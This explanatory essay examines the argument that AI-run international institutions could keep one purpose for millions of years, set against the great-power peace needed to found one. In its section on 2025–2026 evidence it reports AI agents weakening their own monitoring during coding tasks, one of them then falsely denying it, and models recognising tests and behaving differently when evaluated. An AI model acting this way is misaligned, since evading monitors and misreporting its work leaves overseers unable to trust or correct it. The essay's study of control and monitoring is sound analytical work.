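# Long-lived international institutions for governing advanced AI: feasibility, power and the need for great-power peace

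## The claim and the objection

A long-lived international institution for governing advanced AI is a hypothetical body that states would create by agreement and AI systems would run, and that would keep to one purpose for far longer than any government has lasted. Researchers take the idea seriously because AI systems do not age as officials do and their owners can copy them exactly, so an institution staffed by AI might avoid some of the usual reasons institutions change. Whether this is desirable depends on the purpose. Preventing nuclear war for a million years would be a great achievement, but using machines to enforce one ruler's religion for that long could be a catastrophe.

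*AGI and lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that a long-lived international institution for governing advanced AI is technically possible. They posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum on 29 October 2022, and the research organisation Forethought released the full document in 2023. The main objection is that founding such an institution would take more peace between the strongest states than the world is likely to have. The claim and the objection can both be true, because the claim is about whether the institution is technically possible and the objection is about whether it is likely to be founded.

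### The three parts of the claim

All three parts assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any human's work.

1. People will be able to store detailed specifications of values and goals far into the future, with no loss of information.
2. Given enough investment, people will be able to build AI-run institutions that very probably pursue those values, competently and faithfully, until something outside stops them or the values themselves call for a stop.
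3. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to found such an institution, and arm it against external threats, it could keep going for millions of years at least, and perhaps for trillions.

Part one rests on digital error correction and keeping copies in many places. Part two rests on testing, resetting and supervising the AI systems. Part three rests on the number of loyal AI systems that a dominant body could deploy against any challenger.

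In the Forethought text, the authors call their arguments about storage and outside disruption solid. They are less certain that AI systems would stay faithful, since they cannot list and exclude every way a system's goals might change. They are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because that claim allows for complete stagnation. It therefore covers an institution that lasts by stopping economic growth and new technology, which few founders would want. They think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be feasible, leaving aside encounters with alien civilisations, and they regard a probability of at least 20% as fairly robust.

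### A ban on weapons as the running example

One of the paper's examples is a body that enforces a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. Suppose it only inspects laboratories and factories and destroys forbidden weapons. Its founders would have to store an idea of what counts as a forbidden weapon that is good enough to cover weapons nobody has invented yet (part one). Its AI inspectors would have to keep wanting to enforce the ban (part two). And the body would have to be secure against overthrow by anyone, including the states that founded it (part three).

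In this argument, AGI means AI advanced enough that someone could build a system which performs all tasks at least as well and at least as cheaply as any particular human. Cost matters as well as skill because the weapons-ban body would need soldiers, technicians and people to run its power stations. If human labour remained cheaper for some of those jobs, the body would have reason to keep depending on humans, who can strike, take bribes or change their minds. The argument does not require superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It also allows for a delay between the arrival of AGI and a stable institution, since developing AI with the right stabilising characteristics could take further time.

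Others use "AGI" more loosely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies it to a system that performs at the level of the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Such a system could help to draft the ban but might be unable to do the physical work that enforcement requires, such as repairing the inspectors' vehicles.

AI in December 2026 does not meet the stricter definition. In early 2025 the best models outscored PhD-level experts on a test of difficult science questions. Models now work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They still cannot do every job, including physical work, as well and as cheaply as a person can. The methods for aligning and monitoring them are imperfect.

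Alignment means making an AI system competently pursue the goals its makers intend. The weapons ban requires only a fairly modest degree of alignment. As the Forethought text notes, an AI system enforcing the ban need not decide every borderline case as its creators would have, provided that it stops all egregious uses of the weapons and interferes with very few normal activities. It may make mistakes, but it must never deliberately work against the institution.

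Lock-in is an event after which some important feature of the long-term future is very unlikely to change. Before the event, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and afterwards far fewer outcomes have any real probability. These probabilities are the ones an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating things like the weather as random. Calling an institution "50% likely to be very stable" means giving 50% credence to the possibility that this observer would expect it to last. If the weapons-ban body succeeded, the observer would be unsure before its founding whether anyone would use a forbidden weapon in the next million years, and nearly sure afterwards that nobody would.

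This definition concerns what will predictably happen and leaves open who is able to change it. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in as key aspects of civilisation's future being almost impossible to change. The newer definition avoids that wording because it is hard to say what options an AI has if its makers built it to dislike certain changes. An acknowledged drawback is that the definition covers both a rash decision to freeze one person's opinions and the settled view of a society that has thought for centuries and would still listen to a new argument.

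The last term, "great power", means a state strong enough that no lasting world security arrangement works against its will. This definition exposes a gap in part three, which requires only a "large majority" of economic and military powers. If every great power but one founded the weapons-ban body, they might meet that condition, but the remaining state would keep its arsenal and could in practice block the ban. For the example to work, either all the great powers must consent or the founders must be able to overpower the one that refuses. The objection about peace is strongest in the first case. In the second, the founders may have to fight the war that the body is meant to prevent.

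### Feasibility and likelihood

Feasibility is whether something could be done if enough actors wanted it, and likelihood is the chance that it will happen. The paper is almost entirely about feasibility, with a short discussion of likelihood and an even shorter one of whether anyone should build such an institution. In the comments on *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), the forum version, Jess Riedel repeated that the three authors mostly do not argue that lock-in is desirable or likely. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that feasibility might be the wrong thing to ask about. If the only workable method of lock-in would lose 99% of the universe's potential value, knowing that would matter more than knowing that the method works. Dai then partly withdrew the criticism, since lock-in already seemed feasible if extreme losses were allowed, and said that the interesting question was whether anyone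 could achieve it without losing too much. The same question applies to the weapons ban, because a body that prevents new weapons by forbidding all new physics may be feasible but not worth what it gives up.

The Forethought text also does not claim that the future depends on what people do early on. Perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goal they could not later revise, or perhaps most people, after enough thought, would arrive at similar values anyway. Nor does it claim that extreme stability requires a dominant institution or a great deal of effort. Values might settle by default in a world where technology has stopped changing, people no longer die of old age, and anyone can easily align AI with any goal, so long as no goal gives its holders a competitive advantage. So even if the objection showed that great powers will never found a common body, it would not show that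 the long-term future stays open.

The relation between claim and objection is easiest to see as a product of probabilities, each conditional on AGI and on the step before:

P(the body lasts) = P(the powers agree) × P(it survives its founding) × P(it endures once dominant)

Finnveden and colleagues argue that the last term could be high, but the objection concerns the first two. If, for illustration, agreement has a 2% chance, the middle term is 50% and the last is 90%, the product is 0.9%. Perfect engineering would raise the last term to 100%, but the product to only 1%.

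### Why peace might be the obstacle

To enforce a weapons ban on the United States or China, the body would have to be stronger than either country and any coalition that might turn on it. It would have to be what the paper calls a dominant institution, one that has uncontested military and economic superiority and acts to keep it. Its mandate would then not stay limited to weapons of mass destruction. The Forethought text lists the rise of any competitor of similar strength and unauthorised settlement of space among the things a dominant institution might have to prevent. A great power that signed would permanently give up the option of resisting the body by force, whatever the body later became.

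States also could not hand over that much power in a day. There would be a founding period between the agreement and the new body's dominance, when the signatories still have their armies and the new body cannot yet protect itself or them. During this period, a state could hide weapons, slip its own instructions into the AI systems, or attack before the new body becomes dominant. A government would accept these risks only if it expected its rivals to refrain from attacking, and mostly to keep their word, for the whole period. The agreement needs peace in this sense, which requires more than the absence of war, because two states can avoid fighting while each prepares for the other's treachery.

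The arrival of AGI could make such trust scarcer. The authors observe that wars and shifts of power come largely from social processes and technological progress, and that faster machine thinking would speed up both. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that at ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Finnveden and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from this acceleration, arguing that leaders who wanted only to stay safe and keep their influence for the rest of their lives would have a strong motive to invest in stability. Both inferences seem sound. Fear would increase demand for a common institution while reducing the trust needed to found one.

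A crisis may even be necessary. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), on the global governance of AI, argues that the institutions of world order change substantially only in a crisis, though it cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as proof that states sometimes act swiftly. Since founding the weapons-ban body also requires trust, the objection becomes a dilemma. Great powers might trust one another enough to found it in calm decades but feel no urgency to do so, and by the time a crisis made it urgent, they would have lost that trust.

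Both halves are open to doubt. A bad enough scare might push rivals into an agreement instead of a war, and an agreement might create some of the peace it seems to require, for example by letting each side inspect the other's laboratories. Much depends on whether peace has to come before an agreement or can result from it.

The authors judge that coordination and agreement with other actors are a significantly larger obstacle than economic cost. They speculate that AI itself might help, because rivals could jointly design a system that embodies their compromise and give it the power to enforce it. They also argue that if each year brings some fixed chance of entering a stable state, society will eventually enter one. At 0.1% a year, the chance of doing so within a thousand years is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. On this view, it hardly matters that great powers are unlikely to reach an agreement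 in any given decade.

But several kinds of stable state would end the wait for an agreement. Human extinction is one, under the paper's definition of lock-in, and permanent conquest by a single country would be another. Let *a* be the chance per year of a successful agreement and *b* the chance per year of some other irreversible outcome. If both stay constant, the probability that the agreement comes first is *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* at 0.1% and *b* at 1%, it is about 9%, however long one waits. The objection therefore depends on how likely the necessary peace is compared with everything that might permanently prevent it.

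The nearest documented version of the objection appears in the forum discussion, in an exchange about a world with several competing powers. Lukas Finnveden granted that such rivalry could prevent lock-in in practice, but still saw a non-trivial probability that a dominant institution would come to exist. Finnveden also saw a non-trivial probability that a world of several powers would become stable. All the relevant actors might agree on a compromise institution, or each might make itself stable separately, for instance because defence had become much easier than attack. Finnveden acknowledged that much of the support for these possibilities was that they sounded plausible, and that no great argument favoured a particular alternative. This is weak evidence that a common institution is likely, though the paper did not set out to show that it was.

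The economist Robin Hanson raised a related doubt in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill. Hanson argued that immortality is not enough to produce either stable values or a takeover of the world. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet they often change their values greatly, and a decentralised world of competing immortals is easy to imagine. The point about takeover does not affect part three of the claim, which assumes that the powers have agreed, but it does count against inferring that an institution will arise because it could last. Hanson also warned that a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations is itself a route to lock-in. The weapons-ban body would be such a power, so its founders would have to ask whether they should build it even if they could.

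### What different kinds of evidence can show

Arguments from engineering and from relative strength concern whether the body would last once it existed. They depend on assumptions about machines that nobody has built, and even the best of them could not show whether governments would sign. Bargaining models are more relevant to that question. They can show the conditions under which rivals miss a deal that both would prefer to war, but someone still has to judge whether those conditions would hold for states in the age of AGI.

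Historical data are firmer but less directly relevant. Records of how long institutions last give actual failure rates, but only for institutions with human staff, whom the claim proposes to replace. War statistics can give a rough annual probability of great-power war, but they rest on few events, most of them from before nuclear weapons. They also don't measure trust, which the founding period depends on.

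Diplomatic cases show what great powers have been willing to share when something important was at stake. But the stakes were smaller than they would be with AI, since no great power has yet armed an international body strong enough to coerce it. Draft treaties for AI can show whether workable rules on membership, voting and the use of force can be written. They are weak evidence that states would adopt those rules, because the drafters don't control the armed forces involved.

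## Engineering arguments: keeping an institution's purpose unchanged

Even if the great powers have founded the weapons-ban body and nobody outside it can overthrow it, it could still fail from within. Its record of what the founders wanted might decay. Its AI systems might misapply that record to weapons nobody had imagined at the founding, or their goals might gradually drift away from the ban. Engineers have a good solution to the decay of records, and most of the disagreement is about interpretation and motivation.

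### Storing the purpose

Computers store information as bits, each a 0 or a 1, and a bit occasionally flips by accident, for instance when a cosmic ray hits a memory chip. The usual remedy is to keep several copies of each bit and use the majority value. If the flips are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more likely, the chance that the majority is wrong falls exponentially as the number of copies grows.

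The Forethought paper cites a calculation that Lukas Finnveden made for a reader who asked how much extra storage it would take to keep the chance of any error in a petabyte below 1% for a billion years. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, or 8 × 10^15 bits. Finnveden started from a failure rate for ordinary working memory, about 1.5 × 10^-11 errors per bit per day, and assumed that the computer resets every copy of a bit to the majority value once a day.

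A billion years is 3.65 × 10^11 days. With only one copy, the chance that a given bit never flips in that time is

exp(−1.5 × 10^-11 × 3.65 × 10^11) ≈ 0.4%

The average bit would flip five or six times, so reading it at the end would be no better than tossing a coin. With three copies, the vote goes wrong only if two of them flip on the same day. There are three possible pairs, so the daily chance is 3 × (1.5 × 10^-11)^2, or about 7 × 10^-22. Any particular bit would almost certainly survive, but a petabyte has so many bits that some would still be wrong. Finnveden estimated about a million, though multiplying it out gives nearer two million. With five copies, three have to flip on the same day, and the whole petabyte survives intact with a probability of about 99.99%.

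The authors also have trillions of years in mind. Finnveden's method extends easily to that case:

| Copies of each bit | One petabyte after a billion years | One petabyte after a trillion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about half the bits wrong | about half the bits wrong |
| 3 | about 2 million wrong bits | about 2 billion wrong bits |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 chance of any wrong bit | roughly 1 in 10 chance of any wrong bit |
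| 7 | 5 in a quadrillion chance of any wrong bit | 5 in a trillion chance of any wrong bit |

None of this helps if an earthquake destroys the computer or someone deletes the data by mistake, so the body would also need copies in different places. Finnveden assumed that each site has a 0.1% chance per day of losing its data, or about one loss every three years, which is probably too pessimistic for a careful operator. If the body replaces lost copies within a day, five sites are enough. The probability that all five fail on the same day is 10^-15, so there is about a 99.96% chance that this never happens in a billion years. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of the five sites takes 25 times the original storage.

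Better error-correcting codes need less space than majority voting. By the noisy-channel theorem, encoding a long enough message in a small constant multiple of its length can make errors as rare as one likes. Errors can also build up during long calculations. To correct them, one can run each step on several machines and pass on the most common answer. A calculation of *w* steps then takes work proportional to *w* log *w*, so going from a million steps to a trillion only about doubles the overhead per step. These methods require discrete numbers, which almost all AI systems already use.

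The weak point is the assumption that the sites fail independently. Suppose that each day there were a one-in-a-trillion chance of an event that destroyed all five sites together, or about one such event in 2.7 billion years. The chance of surviving a billion years would fall from 99.96% to about 69%, and adding more sites of the same kind would not help. A worldwide catastrophe or a coordinated attack would be such an event, and whether the body could prevent one depends on its power.

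The scheme also needs constant maintenance. If an entire magnetic drive loses its magnetism, error correction cannot recover the data. Finnveden therefore assumed a working civilisation that supplies electricity, services the machines and copies data off ageing drives. This adds little to the weapons-ban body's task, because it has to keep such a civilisation running anyway. But the archive cannot outlive the institution and be used to revive it later.

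The same reader wondered whether giving 96% of storage to backups would weaken a civilisation against its competitors. Finnveden replied that it would if every bit needed such protection, but that protecting a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers, would take little storage. Reliable storage therefore seems close to a solved problem, at least for a body that already controls the world.

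### Applying it to new cases

A perfectly preserved instruction can still be unclear. People today can read the Bible but cannot find out what its writers would have thought about moral problems created by new technology, because the writers didn't record enough of their views. One proposed solution is to store minds as well as texts. This could be done through whole-brain emulation, which makes a digital copy of a particular person's brain. Another option is a newly designed AI system that has spent a long time asking the founders how their rule should apply to a wide range of difficult cases and can consult a large archive about the founders.

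Suppose that three thousand years after the founding, a company builds self-copying machines for mining asteroids. The machines could also take a city apart, and the founding treaty doesn't mention anything like them. The body starts up its stored judge in exactly the state it was in at the founding, explains the machines to it and asks whether they count as forbidden weapons. The judge has been switched off since the founding, so nothing that has happened since then can have changed its values.

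The judge does have to learn a good deal before it can answer, though. Someone must choose which facts to give it and in what order, and the briefing could be long if the world has changed a lot. The institution also needs a way to tell whether a judge has reacted sensibly to new facts or its values have shifted. One proposed warning sign is a ruling that plainly contradicts a rule the founders stated. A subtler sign is that a less informed copy of the same judge, given a short and accurate summary of the ruling, is confident that it breaks a rule the founders never wanted broken. A third is that the ruling depends on something that should be irrelevant, such as the order in which the judge heard the arguments.

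For an important decision, the body could start many copies of the judge, brief each one differently and have them discuss the case. Some copies could advise on how to brief the others. The authors think this would remove much of the arbitrariness, though perhaps not all of it. If the copies still disagreed, a cautious body could choose an option that was certainly not catastrophic, such as banning the mining machines even if they were probably harmless. It could also keep its AI systems away from whatever argument had caused the disagreement.

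Each inspector could carry its own full understanding of the ban, or all of them could defer to a central group of judges. The authors tentatively prefer the central group when the goal is complex. An inspector that only wants to do what the judges would want will ask when it meets a strange device, whereas one relying on its own values might just act. Deference is also easier to check, because a supervisor can compare an inspector's predictions with the judges' actual decisions, which is a much clearer test than comparing two elaborate sets of values. The drawback is that one corrupted source could mislead every inspector, so the authors suggest keeping several sources and resolving any disagreements between them before anyone acts. Over interstellar distances, inspectors would have to wait years for an answer and would need more judgement of their own.

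This seems a good way to handle ordinary ambiguity in the weapons ban. Founders would no longer have to write a rule that covers every case, but they would have to agree on a judge they all trusted, which rival governments might find just as hard.

### Why correct learning can still change goals

Value drift is a gradual, unintended change in the goals of an AI system or an institution. Error correction does not rule it out, because error correction only ensures that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly. A program that learns from experience could run without error and still end up pursuing different goals.

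People's goals change when they starve, grow older, come under pressure from others or hear a new argument. These tendencies were presumably useful to our ancestors. Developers who understood how training forms an AI system's goals could build one without many of these tendencies. The ability to learn is harder to leave out, because an AI inspector that knew nothing about new chemistry could not recognise a new chemical weapon.

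The risk that learning will change the system's goals depends on how the system represents them. If they are stored in a separate file, perhaps as an explicit formula for scoring outcomes, the system can learn anything without changing them. The remaining problem is storing the file, and Finnveden agreed that most of the precautions against drift would then be unnecessary. Human values seem to consist instead of many intuitions, rules of thumb and patterns of thought, which experience changes. Finnveden mostly had in mind AI systems whose values are like this.

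Goals also depend on concepts, whose meanings can change. For example, an inspector might have the task of stopping weapons that could kill large numbers of people. If digital copies of human minds later exist, the inspector may come to count them as people, or may decide that someone with a backup copy cannot really die. Either change would alter which weapons the ban covers, even though the inspector had made no identifiable error in reasoning. The paper describes changes in the meaning of concepts as especially difficult to handle.

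Their general remedy is to give less power to systems that have been acting and learning for a long time, and more to systems that have changed little. An inspector that can check a factory in a day can be reset to a tested state every evening. A researcher working out how to detect a new type of weapon may need months, and resetting it would erase its work. The body would therefore use copies with much less exposure to the subject to supervise the researcher and approve each new design. These copies would only need to judge whether each step was dangerous, not whether it was the best one. Several nearly identical systems could also do the same task and take a majority vote, which removes drift that is merely random. The body would also keep testing its systems as they learned.

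The paper points out that human institutions already preserve their purposes surprisingly well with staff who are far from sharing them, and that an AI-run body would start with staff who largely did. This is somewhat encouraging, but no human institution has had to meet a standard like the one here. If the annual chance that the body permanently loses its purpose is a constant *h*, the probability that it keeps its purpose for *T* years is exp(−*hT*). To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, *h* must be no more than about one in ten million. The paper contains no estimate of *h*. It offers only the judgment that, more likely than not, an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift that it wanted to eliminate.

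One reason for this judgement is that a body could always fall back on limiting inquiry and technology. If new philosophical arguments threaten its goals, it can refuse to investigate them and, given enough power, stop everyone else from doing so. If new technology keeps raising cases that the founders never considered, it can stop technological development too. In a completely stagnant world, the body would need to learn little, so its goals would have few chances to drift. Depending on when progress stopped, though, it might be unable to leave Earth before changes in the sun end complex life here, one to two billion years from now.

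The paper also acknowledges that frequent resetting and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, and that AI systems might matter morally too. It leaves the ethical question open, partly because unscrupulous founders might use these methods regardless.

### An easier alignment problem

Resetting an inspector to its original state helps only if that state was good. The paper acknowledges that building AI systems that do what their makers want could be very difficult, but argues that a lasting institution needs to solve only a simplified version of the problem.

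One simplification is that AI of roughly human ability would be enough, so the founders would not have to align a system far more intelligent than themselves, whose plans they might be unable to follow. Another is that a dominant institution could forbid unaligned AI systems, so its own systems would not have to compete with them. It could then use slow and wasteful methods, such as spending years studying the workings of a single system before using it. The systems' values would also need to match the founders' only approximately. The paper suggests that some people might prefer one imperfect handover to an AI system, which would never need to hand over again, over a long series of imperfect handovers between human generations.

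A brain emulation of a trusted official would begin with that official's values, but it would drift in the ways people do. Copies of one person could also come into conflict, because people partly care about themselves and each copy would pursue its own happiness. Newly designed AI would probably offer more control over goals and arrive sooner.

The simplification about competitors deserves more suspicion than the others because it holds only once the body is dominant. During the founding period, states and companies would still be competing. Either someone would have to build the body's first AI systems under that pressure, or the competitors would have to agree to slow down. The easier alignment problem therefore assumes some of the cooperation whose likelihood is in dispute. The founders also couldn't count on a second chance. According to the paper, if AGI is in wide use before anyone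 has solved alignment, misaligned AI systems will probably end up ruling the world. Governments would then be unable to found such a body.

These difficulties help to explain why the authors are surer about storage than about drift, even though they know of no credible objection to total stability. Their figure of at least 20% for the feasibility of a trillion-year society is an overall judgement, not derived from failure rates as Finnveden's storage figures were. That estimate should carry much less weight than the 99.99%.

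### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, the computer engineer who questioned the focus on feasibility, also raised a problem that resetting and voting do not obviously solve. In Dai's example, a civilisation has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the best world is the one with the most pleasure and the least pain. It fills space with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems then finds a convincing argument that a new design would be twice as efficient. The argument is wrong and exploits a flaw in reasoning common among the civilisation's AI systems. The new design actually serves some other end.

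The weapons ban could fail in the same way. Suppose an argument wrongly persuades the stored judge that a device is purely defensive, and the judge's way of thinking cannot detect the mistake. Starting a fresh copy won't help, because it thinks in the same way, and even a thousand copies might vote unanimously for the wrong answer.

This is the independence assumption again, applied to judgement instead of memory. Suppose each of five judges has a 1% chance of getting a case wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 cases. But if one case in a thousand contains an argument that fools all of them, the majority is wrong at least once in a thousand cases, however many judges vote. There are good physical reasons to treat small errors in bits as independent, but no such reason applies to copies of one mind, which are attractive precisely because they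 are the same.

The reply from the authors' side partly conceded the point. They agreed that it remains an open question whether a civilisation that wants to keep thinking about its values will converge on the right answers. It could improve its chances by repeating the reasoning under many different conditions and having many different people and AI systems review each argument. They guessed that competent civilisations aiming at correctness would probably succeed, since it is hard to stay wrong forever with enough time, resources and open-mindedness. They were more pessimistic about civilisations strongly attached to their existing views. This exception is a problem for an institution meant to keep one purpose for a million years, because it is built to stay attached to that purpose.

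Adding judges built in different ways would help more than adding copies of one judge, because they would probably share fewer flaws. But the founders would then have to align each design separately, and a disagreement between two designs would not show which was mistaken.

The other option is to prevent the dangerous reasoning altogether. Dai doubted that anyone could design a filter that reliably caught it, because the filter might have the same flaw. The reply was that the civilisation would have to be "unreasonably conservative": most AI systems would stick narrowly to their jobs, a few would work on technology, and none would do anything resembling ethics or philosophy. The same reply described this as a bad idea. Dai also questioned whether technology can be separated from philosophy, since using a new technology safely often involves philosophical questions. For example, whether the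 mining machines are weapons depends on what it means to intend a use and how much risk counts as a threat.

Dai hoped that people might one day understand correct reasoning well enough to build AI systems without such flaws, but did not know how to argue that this was feasible, and neither side claimed to have a proof.

These precautions make it easier to assess Dai's point that what a lock-in would give up matters more than whether it can be done. Storing a few crucial files 25 times over costs almost nothing, and having five inspectors do the work of one is affordable if AI labour is cheap. But forbidding philosophy means that nobody may find out whether the ban was a mistake, and halting technology gives up every future medicine and source of energy. The case for feasibility gets stronger as the precautions require greater sacrifices, and it is strongest for a stagnant world that few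 of the founders would have wanted. A government deciding whether to sign would need to know how much stability it could get from only the precautions that sacrifice little, and the paper has much less on that.

### Evidence from AI systems in 2025 and 2026

Today's AI systems can show whether the difficulties in the argument are real and whether the remedies have begun to work, even though these systems are not AGI and were not built to uphold a treaty for a million years.

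Encouragingly, developers can already produce AI systems with broadly decent aims. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, evhub (2025) judged most current language models "pretty well aligned". The researcher also compared Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, with an ordinary person by asking whose values one would rather have after long reflection, and leaned towards the model but called the choice close. The founders would face nearly the same choice in picking a judge. But these are one researcher's opinions, and the researcher remained very worried about future systems.

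OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that the company had trained to keep working for long periods. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and OpenAI saw failures that its earlier tests had missed. It paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. This supports the view that systems which work for a long time need closer supervision. It also fits the picture of an institution that learns from its mistakes, although OpenAI was able to stop the model and start again, and an institution whose failures involved weapons might not be able to do the same.

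In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal system for detecting misbehaviour while doing coding tasks. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but had read routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely denied doing so. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* noted that OpenAI did not class the incidents among its most severe.

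OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning roughly that the agents pushed too hard to finish their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. It was also testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so. The answer matters a great deal for a lasting institution, which can tolerate misreadings if supervisors usually catch them. But according to the paper, the institution's AI systems must never be inclined to escape supervision, because that inclination would turn their abilities against its safeguards.

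The incidents also have some bearing on Dai's objection. The agents ran on two different OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and within days both had made a similar kind of misreading. Two cases prove little, but they are what one would expect if models from one developer shared weaknesses. A vote among such models would be less reliable than the number of voters suggests.

Much of the proposal relies on thorough testing, which has limits that developers now describe openly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* states that the company cannot put a model into every possible situation and so has to rely on samples. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what the evaluator was looking for unexpectedly respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended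 to do better in real use, but the tests did not reliably estimate how often a model would misbehave.

OpenAI adds that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next, partly because newer models are better at spotting artificial situations. Here too, the easiest way for a body to reduce the problem would be to stop improving its AI. The Forethought paper notes that such a body would never have to test a system more capable than its testers. It could keep examining the same design for centuries, which no company now does.

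Examining a system's internal workings might show what it is aiming at when its behaviour alone can't. The authors thought it more likely than not that an institution could eventually develop AGI with a high degree of transparency, provided that it chose designs partly for being easy to understand and spent heavily on analysing them. A later advance supports this view. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one model to turn another's internal activity into a written description, and a further model to reconstruct the activity from that description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have captured much of that activity. When the researchers applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed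 it was being evaluated without saying so. However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, and the researchers checked their findings by independent methods.

Understanding a whole network has become less of a priority for the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems, as Smith reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but it now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate real misbehaviour and a worry that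 models increasingly reason without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

The retreat from full understanding counts against the authors' optimism, though perhaps not by much. Both teams work for companies in a race, where research that would become useful in thirty years has to compete with work on this year's incidents. A dominant institution would have no competitors and could reject any design it did not understand. But the change of priorities does suggest that full understanding is unlikely to be ready when states have to decide whether to hand over their weapons, if they have to decide soon.

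One argument is that an institution could begin with only enough stability for a few decades and use that time to increase it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of losing its purpose is 0.1% a year in the first century and halves in every century after that. The total hazard is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which never exceeds 0.2, so the probability of keeping the purpose indefinitely is exp(−0.2), or about 82%. If the rate stayed at 0.1% a year, the institution would probably lose its purpose within 700 years. An institution with mediocre stability at the start could therefore still keep its purpose, as long as its stability kept improving. But to keep improving, it would have to go on studying and replacing its AI systems, and each replacement could change the institution's goals.

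## Arguments about power: how one body could become and stay dominant

An AI-run institution could keep its purpose perfectly and still lose the power to act on it. For as long as it exists, the weapons-ban body has to get its inspectors into every suspicious laboratory, even when the owners would rather fight than admit them. In the Forethought paper, Finnveden and colleagues ask whether anything could bring down a body that is already dominant. They discuss much more briefly how a body could become dominant.

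### What a dominant body would need

A dominant body, in this sense, must have military and economic superiority and be able to produce as many reliably loyal AI systems as it wants.

Loyal AI would make a governing body harder to overthrow. Governments usually fall because the army or police launch a coup or stand aside while others do, or because a rebellion succeeds despite resistance from the government's supporters. If loyal AI does all the essential work, from commanding troops to running power stations, no human supporters could bring the body down by changing sides, and a strike couldn't stop anything it depends on. Rebels would have to defeat a far stronger opponent by force.

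The same loyalty would remove the safeguard of human disobedience. *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, a March 2026 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, recalls that East German border guards refused to shoot in 1989, and that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov broke protocol by not reporting a warning of five American missiles, which he judged to be a false alarm. The weapons-ban body could design its AI systems to disobey in such cases, but its hold on power would then depend on when they disobeyed.

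A dominant body can also lose its lead. Suppose it controls 99% of the world economy and an independent region controls 1%, but the region grows five percentage points faster each year. The two would be equal in about a century. A body intended to last a million years therefore has to stop others from catching up, however large its initial lead. One list of what it might have to prevent includes weapons of mass destruction, rival institutions and unauthorised settlement of space.

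Space is on the list because a group beyond the body's reach could build its own civilisation until it became a threat. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* raises the possibility that star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. Whoever holds one at the start could then hold it indefinitely, and a single unauthorised ship could create a permanent exception to the weapons ban. The danger would mostly disappear once the body itself controlled all the accessible resources in space.

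Such a body could make revolution impossible and still let the people under it change its rules by voting, for instance on which weapons to forbid.

### Threats from nature, hackers and aliens

If the body keeps copies of everything important in many places, a local disaster won't destroy it. A global disaster still could, but those are rarer. Toby Ord put the chance that natural events will wipe out humanity or permanently collapse civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 this century. At that rate, the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for a million years (10,000 centuries) would be exp(−1), or 37%. For a 90% chance, the rate would have to be about ten times lower.

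There are good reasons to expect machines to be that much sturdier. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions do most of their worldwide damage by throwing up dust, which blocks sunlight for years and kills plants and the animals that eat them. AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled. Biological diseases could not infect them. In principle, a self-copying program could arise by accident and spread like a disease. But living viruses evolve through copying mistakes, which error correction would almost eliminate in AI systems, and supervisors would watch for any fault that seemed to spread.

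This argument is only about whether the machines would survive, and the founders of a weapons ban would also want people to survive. A volcanic winter could kill most of humanity and leave the body intact. A rich AI economy could probably store food as well as energy, but storing food would have to be part of the body's purpose.

In the very long run, changes in the sun would force the body to leave Earth. It would only need to settle a few nearby solar systems, and messages between them would take a few years. Before leaving, branches that planned to settle further apart could agree on a procedure for resolving any differences.

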